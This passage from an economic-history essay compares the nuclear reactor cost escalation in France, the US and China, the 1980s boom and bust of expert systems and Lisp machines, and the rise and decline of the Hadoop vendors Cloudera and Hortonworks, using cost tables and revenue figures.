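| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 1,440 |

The figure of 1.5 is somewhat fragile because it depends on the cost of the last pair, Civaux. The pair before it, Chooz, was also an N4 design and cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as the first French pair. The average cost per kilowatt of the last series was about 1.65 times that of the first.

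Grubler's figures also include interest during construction, unlike the audited ones. The last series took twice as long to build as the first, so interest added more to its cost. But if EDF spent evenly over the building period, including interest would only raise the increase from 1.65 times to about 1.9 times at a 5% rate, or about 2.2 times at 10%. Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from Grubler's indirect method, which had little data to work with in the 1990s, when EDF was building very few reactors.

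The audited costs also weaken part of his explanation. He blamed the increase mainly on EDF's move away from the tested Westinghouse design, first by adapting it in the P'4 series and then by replacing it in the N4. He also blamed larger reactors and schedules that EDF had stretched because it had ordered too much capacity. Yet the P'4 reactors cost slightly less than the P4 reactors before them. Costs jumped with the second 900 MW series, the move to 1,300 MW and the N4.

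There is some evidence that EDF learned within a series. In each of the three larger designs, the first pair of reactors was the most expensive. Civaux, for example, cost 23% less per kilowatt than Chooz. The smaller designs show no such pattern. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimate that each earlier reactor of the same type lowered a reactor's cost by about 0.6%, while each earlier reactor of any type raised it by about 1.2%.

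That estimate is less secure than it looks, because there are only 29 pairs, and size, building time and total experience all rose together. In an ordinary regression, the effect of experience within a type is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It becomes significant only under principal component regression, which first compresses the seven explanatory variables into two combinations that capture most of the variation. This makes the estimates more precise, but only by assuming that the variables affect cost through those two combinations. In the published version of their paper, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque say that standardisation led to "significant cost reductions", a stronger claim than the ordinary regressions justify. The costs of the later designs are suggestive evidence at most.

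### Seven countries, and a reply

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that the case for negative learning rested on too few countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls negative learning an extraordinary claim, since people in other fields rarely get worse at a task by doing more of it.

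Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who wrote the best-known American and French studies, replied in the same journal. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) objects above all to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest, a large part of what a reactor costs its owner. For a plant with an overnight cost of $1,000 per kilowatt, spent evenly and borrowed at 5%, interest adds about $130 per kilowatt if construction takes five years and about $290 if it takes ten. Any assessment of whether reactors were worth buying has to include that interest. But interest rates rise and fall for reasons unrelated to reactors, so overnight cost is the better guide to whether builders were using more labour and materials.

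Some of their complaints about the data are stronger than others. For France, the seven-country study used the audit office's total of €73 billion, which leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. Adding those costs and EDF's own figure for interest brings the total to €106 billion. French reactors therefore cost more than the study implied, but the trend changes only if the missing costs fell mainly on later reactors. The complaint about a chart comparing nuclear power with renewables is stronger. The chart left out West Germany, Canada and India, where nuclear costs had risen, as well as wind power and most of the fall in solar panel prices.

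South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where overnight costs appeared to fall in the modern era. Its figures came from the national nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. Lovering and colleagues had not released their data when the reply appeared, so nobody else could check the Korean figures. The decline may well be real, but it only weakly supports a general conclusion.

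The falls in cost before 1970 are also poor evidence. Early demonstration plants were a small fraction of the size of later reactors, and General Electric and Westinghouse sold the turnkey plants that followed at a loss. If the American data are based on the prices utilities paid for those plants, part of the apparent fall in cost was the manufacturers' loss.

Most of these criticisms are still valid, but they don't establish a law of negative learning. Koomey and colleagues write that there is no single trend for all reactors, and at best one for each country, shaped by its institutions and technology. The seven-country study reached a similar conclusion. Both sides can accept that costs rose in almost every country after 1970, and far more in the United States than elsewhere.

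### Where the extra money went

National averages can hide learning. If each new design costs more than the last, the average can rise even while every design gets cheaper with repetition. Eash-Gates and colleagues checked for this in the four standard American designs with more than 8 GW of capacity each. Costs rose within all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three and among the cheapest in the fourth. Plants with the same reactor still differed in their buildings, sites and builders, so they were not exact copies.

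They then split the cost of one common Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of the building site, and compared 1976 with 1987. Each account's share of the increase is its own change divided by the change in the total:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{c_{i,1987} - c_{i,1976}}{C_{1987} - C_{1976}}$$

If the cost of the whole plant had risen from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt and the cost of site supervision from $50 to $250, for example, supervision would account for $200 of the $2,000 increase, or 10%. Indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the actual increase. The reactor design hardly changed over those years, so most of the extra money went on organising and checking the work.

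A government database of plant costs listed reasons in 1988 for the rising cost of reactors. Safety rules multiplied, and designers changed their plans to comply, often after construction had begun, so crews had to tear out and redo finished work. Engineers couldn't complete designs far enough ahead of construction, managers spent their time on inspections, and morale fell. Each of these problems also lengthened construction, so owners paid supervisors and interest on loans for more years.

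The effects are easiest to follow in the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled its direct cost per unit of plant capacity as

$$C = \sum_i \frac{V_i}{Q}\left(f_i\,p_i + \frac{w_i}{v_i}\right)$$

where *Q* is the plant's capacity, *V* is the volume of each part of the structure, *f* is the fraction of it that consists of a given material, *p* is the material's price, *w* is the hourly wage and *v* is the volume that a worker installs in an hour. Between 1976 and 1987 the dimensions stayed the same, but *v* fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Halving *v* doubles the labour cost of every cubic metre, even if wages don't change. Productivity in construction as a whole fell by only about 14%. The sharpest drop on nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile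 Island accident, which therefore did raise the cost of plants already under way.

Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, which required separating the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick. This change accounted for most of the increase in the building's direct cost after 1987. At the two American sites that began building AP1000s, workers also placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than assumed in the industry's cost guidelines.

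It is hard to say how much of this was due to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost to safety staff and procedures interfering directly with the work. Regulation's full effect was probably larger, because new rules also caused many of the design changes and much of the rework. But the containment building is only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, and the rest of the plant may have grown more expensive for different reasons. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, blames rising regulation for most of the growth in labour costs. However, workers on nuclear sites were idle for about three quarters of their scheduled hours, and missing tools and materials explained 27% of that idle time. Better management could have fixed those shortages under the same rules.

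### What China changes

China has built more reactors than any other country in the past two decades. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled their costs in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, a comment in *Nature*. Overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least doubled in France. In China they halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese reactors usually take five or six years to build.

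These figures call for some caution. In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a talk at Harvard, Liu explained that he had gathered them from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and developers' environmental assessments. Most sources gave only total investment, so he removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5%. Independent auditors haven't checked the results, which was also the objection to the Korean data. The sources do record bad news, though, such as the Taishan plant ending up about 70% over its initial budget.

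Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in costs mainly to Chinese firms replacing foreign suppliers. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imports, and plants with a higher share of domestic content were cheaper. This correlation doesn't prove that domestic content lowered costs, because the plants with the most foreign content were often the first of their design in China, and first plants tend to be expensive anyway. But the explanation fits the timing, since replacing imports lowers costs only once, and little is left to replace after Chinese firms make nearly everything.

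China is therefore a poor example of learning by doing. Liu found no statistically significant learning in one of the two main Chinese designs, and in the other he couldn't separate learning from the switch to domestic suppliers. More experienced construction firms put up the buildings faster, but more experienced installation firms took longer to fit the equipment, which differed between designs and kept getting more complicated. At plants with two reactors, the second took about as long to build as the first. A Chinese reactor that costs about $2,000 per kilowatt at home costs twice that in Pakistan, so the low cost seems to depend on suppliers, labour and finance that an exporter can't take abroad.

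### The technology or the way it was built

The steep rise in American reactor costs came mostly from the way the United States built its reactors. France started from the same Westinghouse designs, and its audited costs rose by about two thirds over 25 years, while American costs rose at least sevenfold. China kept its costs roughly level while expanding much faster. If the technology itself had driven the increase, costs would have risen at more similar rates in the three countries.

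The technology probably does explain why costs never fell far. Reactors are so large that even a big programme builds few of them. France's 58 reactors represent fewer than six doublings of the number built, spread over six designs. If each doubling cut costs by 5%, the tenth reactor of a design would cost only 16% less than the first, and a new design would lose some of that saving. Workers also assemble most of a reactor on site, where conditions vary, whereas factories make solar panels by the million. With steadier designs and better management, American utilities might have finished many more of the reactors they ordered, at roughly the price they expected. Even then, other countries' experience gives little reason to think that electricity would have become cheap enough to transform the industries that used it.

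## Expert systems and Lisp machines in the 1980s

The first commercial boom in artificial intelligence left much less behind than the boom in nuclear reactors, which kept supplying electricity long after American utilities stopped ordering them. In the mid-1980s, large companies and the US military bought expert systems, and many also bought Lisp machines to write and run the programs. Sales of Lisp machines peaked around 1986, and the largest manufacturer was bankrupt by early 1993.

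*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) is the fullest account of the companies. This MIT thesis draws on the trade press and more than twenty interviews. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year, so the market totals below are approximate.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has a set of if-then rules, a list of facts about the case at hand, and an inference engine, which is the program that decides which rule to apply next. Programmers known as knowledge engineers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists. A hypothetical system for checking computer orders might have these four:

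- **Controller rule.** If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller board.
- **Cabinet rule.** If the boards and fillers outnumber the slots, add a cabinet with four more slots.
- **Power rule.** If there are two cabinets but only one power supply, add a power supply.
- **Filler rule.** If a slot is empty, put a filler in it.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with four slots, four boards to go in them, and a disk drive. At first only the controller rule applies, so the engine adds a controller board. The five boards now outnumber the slots, so the cabinet rule adds a cabinet. The power rule then adds a second power supply, and the filler rule fills the three slots that are still empty. The engine stops when no rule applies any more, having added everything else the disk drive needs.

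Working from facts to conclusions like this is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for rules that would establish it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, used backward chaining. One of its rules for patients with meningitis was that if the infection might be bacterial, no organisms were visible in the stained culture and the patient had serious burns, there was "suggestive evidence" for a particular bacterium. MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's.

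The Stanford group later removed the medical rules and kept the engine. Software companies sold similar engines as "shells", which buyers had to fill with their own rules.

### XCON and the cost of changing the rules

Orders for the VAX computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large manufacturer, were hard to get right. The options depended on one another and competed for space and power, and a machine wouldn't work if the order left out a filler part. In the late 1970s DEC paid John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to develop XCON, an expert system that turned an order into a complete, working configuration. XCON became one of the industry's showcases. In 1984 DEC paid $2 million for 10% of Carnegie Group, a company that McDermott had helped found.

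XCON's rules were hard to change, according to a reader's comment on *AI memories*, a post by the former industry analyst Curt Monash on Software Memories. The commenter says he helped move XCON from research into everyday use at DEC. McDermott would visit, learn some new rules from an expert and add them, and the program would then loop endlessly. The developers spent hours finding the cause, only to run into the next loop. They eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order. This gave up much of the appeal of an expert system, which was that the engine would choose the right rule by itself. The commenter still calls XCON quite useful. Nobody has verified his account, but the problem he describes is easy to reproduce.

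Suppose an engineer adds a fifth rule to the example above: if there are two power supplies, add a board to monitor them. If the engine applies this rule before the filler rule, the board goes into an empty slot. If it applies the filler rule first, no slots are empty, so the cabinet rule adds another cabinet just for the board, and the customer pays for it. Each rule is sensible, and the mistake comes only from the order in which the engine applies them.

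In the worst case an engineer has to check every new rule against every existing one. A system with *n* rules then needs

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

checks, which is 1,225 for 50 rules and 124,750 for 500. Dividing the rules into separate groups avoids many of these checks, but the work still tends to grow faster than the number of rules. Douglas Lenat, then an AI researcher at Stanford, saw this coming in the early 1980s. He described his worry in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of people who had run or worked for the expert-system companies. Adding one more rule shouldn't take longer just because a system already has a lot of them, but he expected that it would.

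Some expert systems were worth building. American Express used one to help its staff decide whether to approve card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Phillips cites a 1987 *Forbes* article that put the annual return on the investment at 45 to 67% from productivity savings alone. Monash remembers a United Airlines employee telling a conference in 1984 that a flight-pricing system was gaining the airline more than $100 million a year. Monash assumed that the man had misspoken, though others in the room believed him. If the figure was right, United gained more from that system in a year than the expert-system vendors' total sales in 1985. United had built it in-house, so it added nothing to the vendors' revenue.

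### Why Lisp programs needed a special machine

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that stores both data and programs as lists. A Lisp program can build and rearrange its lists while it runs, which suits a system whose facts and rules keep changing. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the leading Lisp machine company, why the computers of the 1970s ran such programs badly.

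One reason to use a Lisp machine was memory. Each link in a Lisp list needs two addresses, one for the item and one for the next link. DEC's PDP-10, the best alternative, packed both into a single 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each address, enough for 262,144 locations, and a large expert system needed far more.

Another reason was that Lisp programmers don't have to declare whether a variable will hold a number, text or a list, so the computer has to check while the program is running. Ordinary computers did this with extra instructions, which slowed them down. A Lisp machine used 4 of the 32 bits in each word as a tag for the type. It also had built-in instructions for common Lisp operations and for garbage collection, which recovers memory that a program no longer needs. A short program for calculating factorials took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on an early Lisp machine.

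A Lisp machine gave each programmer a whole computer. Weinreb, one of the founders of Symbolics, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen researchers at MIT had shared a computer with a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory. Lisp machines had windows and a mouse, and users could pause a running program, correct it and let it continue. The chief executive of Symbolics claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on one. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but several veterans of the software companies said in 2018 that they still hadn't found anything as good.

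Researchers at MIT had a prototype Lisp machine by 1974. In 1980 members of the group founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Xerox and Texas Instruments later sold Lisp machines too.

### What the companies earned

Symbolics was the largest company in the business. These are its revenues in millions of dollars, from Graylin and colleagues:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
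|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics's product revenue fell by 45%, or $46 million, in two years. Revenue from training and consulting doubled, but that offset only $13 million of the decline. The trade press estimated the Lisp machine market at $200 million in 1986 and Symbolics's share at 58%, or $116 million, which is close to the company's own figures. LMI had 13% of the market and filed for bankruptcy in April 1987.

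Expert-system sales were $74 million in 1985. The next year *Business Week* printed a forecast of $800 million for 1990, which required growth of about 61% a year:

$$\left(\frac{800}{74}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 0.61$$

Forecasts for the AI market as a whole were higher still. In 1986 they ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion for 1990. Phillips reports that actual revenue averaged around $400 million. She doesn't give the year, but her source is a *Wall Street Journal* article from July 1990. If the figure is for about 1990, the lowest forecast was five times actual revenue. The $800 million forecast for expert systems would also have been at least twice too high, because the whole industry earned only half that.

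Expert-system sales in 1985 and Lisp machine sales in 1986 add up to less than $300 million, so claims that AI was a billion-dollar industry in the 1980s need some care. A total of $1 billion would probably have to include research contracts, ordinary computers or the salaries of customers' own programmers.

Four companies dominated expert-system software, and the trade press called them the Gang of Four.

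| Company | Founded | Raised by 1986 | Revenue | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15m | Mostly consulting, 1988–90 | Split up in 1995; customer-service software |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29m | $22m in 1989, its last profitable year as of 1999 | Business-planning software |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17m | $14m in 1988, with a loss of $10m | Merged around the end of 1988 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11m | 90% custom work in 1986, 70% in 1990 | Sold to the IT firm Logica in 1998 |

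By 1986 investors had put $72 million into these four companies, about as much as customers spent on expert systems from all vendors in 1985.

### Cheaper computers

In 1988 the main Symbolics range cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun workstations started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for most purposes and could run a growing amount of other software. Weinreb says that Lisp on ordinary hardware was never quite as good as on a Symbolics machine, but that the difference stopped being worth the money.

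Lisp machine companies had far fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of designing hardware than the makers of general-purpose chips did. Symbolics built only one or two thousand of its main model, the 3600, and there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world by 1988. A processor that cost $20 million to design would add $10,000 to the price of each machine if the company sold 2,000 of them, and $100 if it sold 200,000.

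Delays made this worse. If the speed of ordinary chips doubles every 18 months, a machine that is two years late competes with chips about 2.5 times as fast as its designers expected. The 3600 was about a year late, and its successor was about two years late.

Symbolics also had few potential customers left by 1987, because it mostly sold to people who wrote Lisp programs, and nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The company had hoped to reach buyers who weren't programmers by having other firms write applications for its machines and sell the two together, but Weinreb says that only one firm ever did.

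Bad management contributed as well. Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need, and it insisted on designing its own monitors. But LMI, Texas Instruments and Xerox also left the market, and it's unlikely that four quite different companies failed mainly because of bad management.

The software companies did badly partly because much of the early demand had never come from businesses that needed an expert system for their daily work. Cheaper software also hurt them, since IntelliCorp's shell cost $60,000 and by 1988 a rival was selling one for $99. Cheap workstations can't explain the poor results, because the software companies could move their products to the new computers and eventually did. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would drop Lisp for C, a language that ordinary computers ran well. If businesses had badly wanted expert systems, cheaper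 hardware should have increased sales.

### Pilot projects, defence money and consulting

Mark Fox, one of Carnegie Group's founders, said at the 2018 meeting that many of its clients had no particular problem to solve and paid for projects to evaluate what AI could do in their organisations. A 1986 study for the accountants Coopers & Lybrand found a similar attitude in finance, where most executives were unenthusiastic about expert systems but a significant percentage felt it was too risky to stay out.

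Revenue from pilot projects can grow very fast and then vanish. Suppose 50 companies a year each pay $500,000 for a pilot, earning the vendors $25 million. If one pilot in ten leads to a working system that costs its owner $200,000 a year, each year's pilots produce only $1 million of continuing revenue. To keep pilot revenue level, the vendors need 50 new customers every year, and eventually every large company has tried the technology. Phillips found that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use. Her evidence is mostly interviews and press reports, so the true proportion is uncertain.

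Some customers of expert-system companies also owned shares in them. DEC, Texas Instruments, Ford and Boeing bought stakes in Carnegie Group and at the same time promised to give it work. Ford put about $14 million into Inference in a deal that combined shares, development contracts and rights to technology. These companies wanted early access to AI, and their contracts are weak evidence of what other customers would have paid.

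The Defense Department was another unusual customer. Its research agency, DARPA, funded AI research and bought AI products, and Phillips says its spending alone made up a large part of the market. DARPA began cutting that spending in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues link many of Symbolics's sales to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Weinreb doubts this and thinks the money came from DARPA's research grants. In both accounts, the buyers were spending public research money and didn't have to show that the machines paid for themselves.

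Investors also misread the software companies' revenue. Shells were too difficult for most corporate programmers, who knew COBOL and had never seen Lisp, so the vendors had to do much of the development themselves. IntelliCorp's engineers built or closely helped build most of the successful systems that used its shell. In the second half of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter.

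Because a second copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, a software company can double its sales without doubling its staff, whereas a consulting firm can't. Yet in March 1986 Teknowledge sold shares to the public at 81 times its annualised earnings, a price that made sense only if its profits were about to multiply. For that to happen, its software would have had to start selling without the consultants, and it never did.

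Lisp machines and expert system software failed for somewhat different reasons. Cheaper workstations would have ended the Lisp machine business even if expert systems had flourished. The software companies lost their market because most customers tried the technology, found it expensive to build and maintain, and didn't adopt it widely. Defence cuts hurt both businesses at about the same time.

### Did expert systems survive under another name?

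Weinreb argues that rule-based systems are widely used today, though often not in Lisp. On this view, expert systems succeeded, and people stopped calling them AI once they became ordinary software. The title of Phillips's thesis is a joke about this habit.

Some expert-system software survived. Aion, a 1980s shell for IBM mainframes, was still on sale in 2018. Neuron Data, which sold a shell for personal computers, had more than ten thousand licensees and eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. NASA's own version of Inference's shell, which it licensed cheaply, spread widely. Some of Lisp's features also survived. Weinreb credits the language with helping to make garbage collection normal in later languages such as Java.

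However, this argument can easily credit expert systems with too much, because nearly every program contains if-then statements, and programmers were writing them long before anyone sold an expert system. Products that descend directly from the 1980s companies are a fairer test, and most of those businesses stayed small. Gensym, which LMI's software group founded in 1986, was one of the survivors. In the late 1990s it had annual revenue of $35 million but a market value of only about $20 million.

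Expert systems also never became much cheaper to build, whereas a general-purpose technology should. Lenat thought each system was expensive partly because it started with no common sense, and that a shared store of everyday knowledge could cut the cost of building one by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He began work on that store, called Cyc, in 1984 and expected it to take ten years. In 1999, a consumer product was still estimated to be about ten years away. AI later succeeded commercially, but mostly with systems that learn from data instead of following handwritten rules.

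Expert systems therefore count as a small, lasting industry, but they didn't become a general-purpose technology. The Lisp machine industry didn't last.

### The five measures

1. **Peak revenue or orders.** Sales of Lisp machines were about $200 million in 1986, of which Symbolics had a little over half. Expert-system sales were $74 million in 1985. The AI industry as a whole probably earned around $400 million a year near the end of the decade.
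2. **Share of GDP.** Less than 0.03%, even for the $400 million. That is the share of the 1973 GDP of $1.43 trillion, and the economy was much larger by the 1980s. Reactor orders at their peak were at least 60 times as large relative to the economy.
3. **Growth in the three years before the peak.** Graylin and colleagues describe a market that was doubling every year. Trade estimates of Lisp machine sales rose from about $85 million in mid-1985 to $200 million in 1986, though the two figures come from different sources.
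4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Large companies paid, often from budgets for research and pilot projects, and some of them owned shares in their suppliers. The Defense Department paid for much of the rest, both directly and through research grants. A few users, such as American Express, bought systems that clearly paid for themselves.
5. **What remained ten years later.** By 1996 Symbolics had gone bankrupt and Texas Instruments and Xerox had stopped selling Lisp machines. All four of the main software companies survived in some form, mostly by selling other kinds of software. Rule engines were still in use inside business programs.

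## Hadoop and the big-data vendors of the 2010s

By the early 2010s many large companies were collecting more data than their databases could handle. Hadoop let them spread the work over ordinary computers, and the start-ups Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR sold and supported it. The technology research firm Forrester estimated in *The Cloud Is Disrupting Hadoop* that companies would spend $800 million on Hadoop software and related services in 2017. Four years later Hortonworks had merged into Cloudera, and Cloudera had left the stock market.

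Hadoop's customers mostly kept analysing large amounts of data, but many started paying other companies for the tools. Most customers of the expert-system companies, by contrast, had tried the technology and never adopted it widely.

### Counting words on many machines

Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella developed Hadoop for a search engine called Nutch, and Yahoo later began using it, according to Datanami's *Hitting the Reset Button on Hadoop* (2019). A search engine has to process far more web pages than one computer can store, so Hadoop splits the data into blocks and stores them on many machines. Each machine processes the blocks it already holds, because copying a short program to every machine is much quicker than moving the data.

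The programmer writes two functions, called map and reduce, and Hadoop runs them on all the machines. The standard example is counting how often each word occurs in a file. Here the file has nine words, and three machines hold three words each.

| Machine | Its block | After map | After shuffle | After reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rain and wind | rain 1, and 1, wind 1 | and 1, 1; rain 1, 1, 1 | and 2, rain 3 |
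| B | wind and sun | wind 1, and 1, sun 1 | sun 1, 1 | sun 2 |
| C | rain rain sun | rain 1, rain 1, sun 1 | wind 1, 1 | wind 2 |

In the map step, each machine writes a 1 next to every word in its block. In the shuffle, the machines exchange these pairs over the network until all the pairs for a given word are on one machine, so machine A ends up with every "and" and every "rain". In the reduce step, each machine adds up the 1s for each of its words. No machine holds the whole file, so a company with a much larger file can add machines.

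Hadoop saves time mainly by reading data from many disks at once. A disk that reads 100 megabytes a second needs almost 28 hours to read 10 terabytes, but a hundred such disks can do it in 17 minutes. With that many cheap machines, some will break during a job, so Hadoop keeps copies of each block of data on several machines and reruns any lost work elsewhere. Companies therefore didn't need expensive, highly reliable hardware, and the software was free. *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2016) reports that the retailer Sears used Hadoop to cut the time for a marketing analysis from six weeks to one week, and for some purposes to a day.

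Hadoop was less good at giving quick answers. It works in batches, so an answer arrives only after the machines have gone through all the data. Managers who wanted answers sooner still needed a data warehouse, a database organised for analysis. The industry analyst Park (2019) argues in *The Death of Big Data and the Emergence of the Multicloud Era* that Hadoop never became fast enough to replace the data warehouse, even with extra tools.

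The extra tools also made Hadoop hard to run. Vendors were shipping it with more than 30 sub-projects, so an update could break compatibility between any of at least 435 pairs of programs. Datanami reports that around 2015 customers began to complain about software that wasn't integrated and projects that never entered production.

### What the vendors earned

Because anyone could download Hadoop for free, the vendors sold subscriptions to tested versions with technical support, and charged separately for training and consulting. Hortonworks offered only open-source software, while Cloudera added some programs of its own.

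| Year | Cloudera revenue ($m) | Cloudera net loss ($m) | Hortonworks revenue ($m) | Hortonworks net loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 109.1 | 135.4 | – | – |
| 2015 | 166.0 | 203.1 | 122 | – |
| 2016 | 272.5 | 158.4 | 184.5 | 251.7 |
| 2017 | 372.3 | 369.7 | 261.8 | 204.5 |
| 2018 | 479.9 | 192.6 | – | – |
| 2019 | 794.2 | 336.6 | merged | merged |
| 2020 | 869.3 | 162.7 | merged | merged |

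Cloudera's financial years end on 31 January, so "2017" means the year to January 2018. Its 2018 figures include four weeks of Hortonworks' results. Cloudera's figures up to 2018 come from its *Form 10-K* (2019), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, and those for the last two years come from StorageNewsletter's *Cloudera* (2021). Hortonworks (2018) gives that company's results for 2016 and 2017, and its 2015 revenue is calculated from the 51% growth for 2016 announced in Hortonworks (2017).

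The two companies had combined revenue of $634 million in 2017, about four fifths of Forrester's estimate for the whole market, so the figures are consistent. Neither figure includes what customers spent on their own hardware and staff.

This revenue was good by the standards that the expert-system companies failed. Consulting and other services fell from a third of Cloudera's revenue in 2014 to 15% in 2018, so it became a software business, which Teknowledge never did. No customer provided more than 10% of its revenue, and the buyers included banks, manufacturers, telecoms companies and public bodies.

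But this revenue was expensive to win, and shareholders in effect paid for part of the growth. In 2017 both companies spent about three quarters of their revenue on sales and marketing, although a one-off charge for share-based pay inflated Cloudera's figure. Competition also forced Cloudera to discount its products, according to Fortune (2017).

The largest of those shareholders was the chipmaker Intel, which put $740 million into Cloudera in 2014 at $30.92 a share. Daly's *An earthbound IPO for Cloudera* gives the valuation as $4.1 billion, or about 38 times Cloudera's revenue that year. Cloudera went public in April 2017 at $15 a share, less than half of what Intel had paid, even though its annual revenue had grown two and a half times.

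### A merger between two growing companies

Judged by revenue alone, Cloudera and Hortonworks were both healthy, growing businesses when they announced their merger in October 2018. *Cloudera, Hortonworks Stocks Soar as the Big-Data Rivals Announce a $5.2B Merger* (Kelleher, 2018) puts revenue over the previous year at $411 million for Cloudera and $309 million for Hortonworks. Hortonworks' revenue in the third quarter of 2018 was $87.2 million, according to the filings index Docoh, up 26% from $69.0 million a year earlier (Hortonworks, 2017). Its growth had slowed from 44% at the end of 2017, partly because a new accounting standard reduced its reported revenue.

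Cloudera and Hortonworks expected their merger to save $125 million a year and to bring in more than $1 billion of revenue by the end of 2020. Cloudera reported that its recurring revenue, the annual value of its current subscriptions, was growing 24% just after the merger (Cloudera, 2019) and 11% a year later (Cloudera, 2020).

At the end of May 2019, MapR warned California's labour authorities that it expected to lay off 122 people after an "extremely poor" quarter and a failed search for funding, CIO Dive reported. In early June, Cloudera announced that its chief executive was leaving and published a disappointing forecast. Its shares lost a third of their value, even though it had beaten revenue expectations for the quarter that had just ended. The merger was part of the problem, because Cloudera had promised a combined product by the end of the year and existing customers put off buying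 more until they could see it.

Cloudera's revenue for 2020 was $869 million, short of the $1 billion target and only 9% higher than the year before. Private-equity firms bought the company in 2021. Cloudera (2021) reported that operations had generated $156 million in cash over the previous year, so the company hardly needed rescuing.

### Why the vendors lost

Most accounts attribute Hadoop's decline to the cloud. In a Hadoop cluster, the same machines store and process the data, so a company that needs more storage has to buy more processors too, and both sit idle between jobs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell storage and computing separately. Customers keep their data in an object store, a cheap service for holding files of any kind, and rent computers only while a job is running.

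A company that owns 100 machines but runs jobs for only two hours a day pays for 2,400 machine-hours daily and uses 200. If it rented machines for just those two hours, at three times the hourly cost of owning them, its computing bill would still fall by three quarters, though it would pay for storage separately. Forrester quotes an insider who admitted that with a real understanding of the cloud, "we would not have designed Hadoop the way we did".

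Spark, a newer open-source program, replaced the map and reduce steps for many jobs. Hadoop's original engine writes its results to disk after each round of work, whereas Spark keeps them in memory where it can. If a machine-learning program goes over the same data 20 times, Spark may need to read it from disk only once. Spark's speed didn't necessarily hurt Cloudera, which adopted it early. But Spark could also work directly on cloud storage, without the rest of Hadoop, and Databricks, a company that Spark's creators founded, sold it that way.

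Because Hadoop was free software, Amazon could offer it to its own customers without paying Cloudera, and earn money on the storage and computing. This left the vendors vulnerable, and Cloudera's own programs didn't save it. But it doesn't explain the timing of their decline, since they had grown quickly for years while giving Hadoop away.

Skilled people were also scarce from the start of the boom, and Sears was already struggling to hire Hadoop specialists in 2012. One executive in insideHPC's *The Future of Open Source Big Data Platforms* says that Hadoop provided cheap storage on a large scale, but that the market greatly underestimated the number of engineers needed to run it. The shortage probably limited how many companies could use Hadoop and gave those that did a reason to leave once a cloud company offered to run the machines.

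Buno Pati, who ran a data-software company, disagreed that the cloud was to blame. He told Datanami that customers were reacting to badly set expectations. He said Hadoop was closer to a specialised operating system, but vendors had sold it as though it came with applications. The chief executive of Teradata, whose data warehouses competed with Hadoop, told the same publication that large European customers were writing off $250 million of Hadoop investments and moving entirely to the cloud.

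The growth of Snowflake, which sells a cloud data warehouse, supports the cloud explanation. Its revenue grew by 117% in the quarter to January 2021 (Snowflake, 2021), while Cloudera's grew by 7%. If customers had been disappointed with large-scale data analysis in general, Snowflake should have suffered too.

### Whether Hadoop made its users more productive

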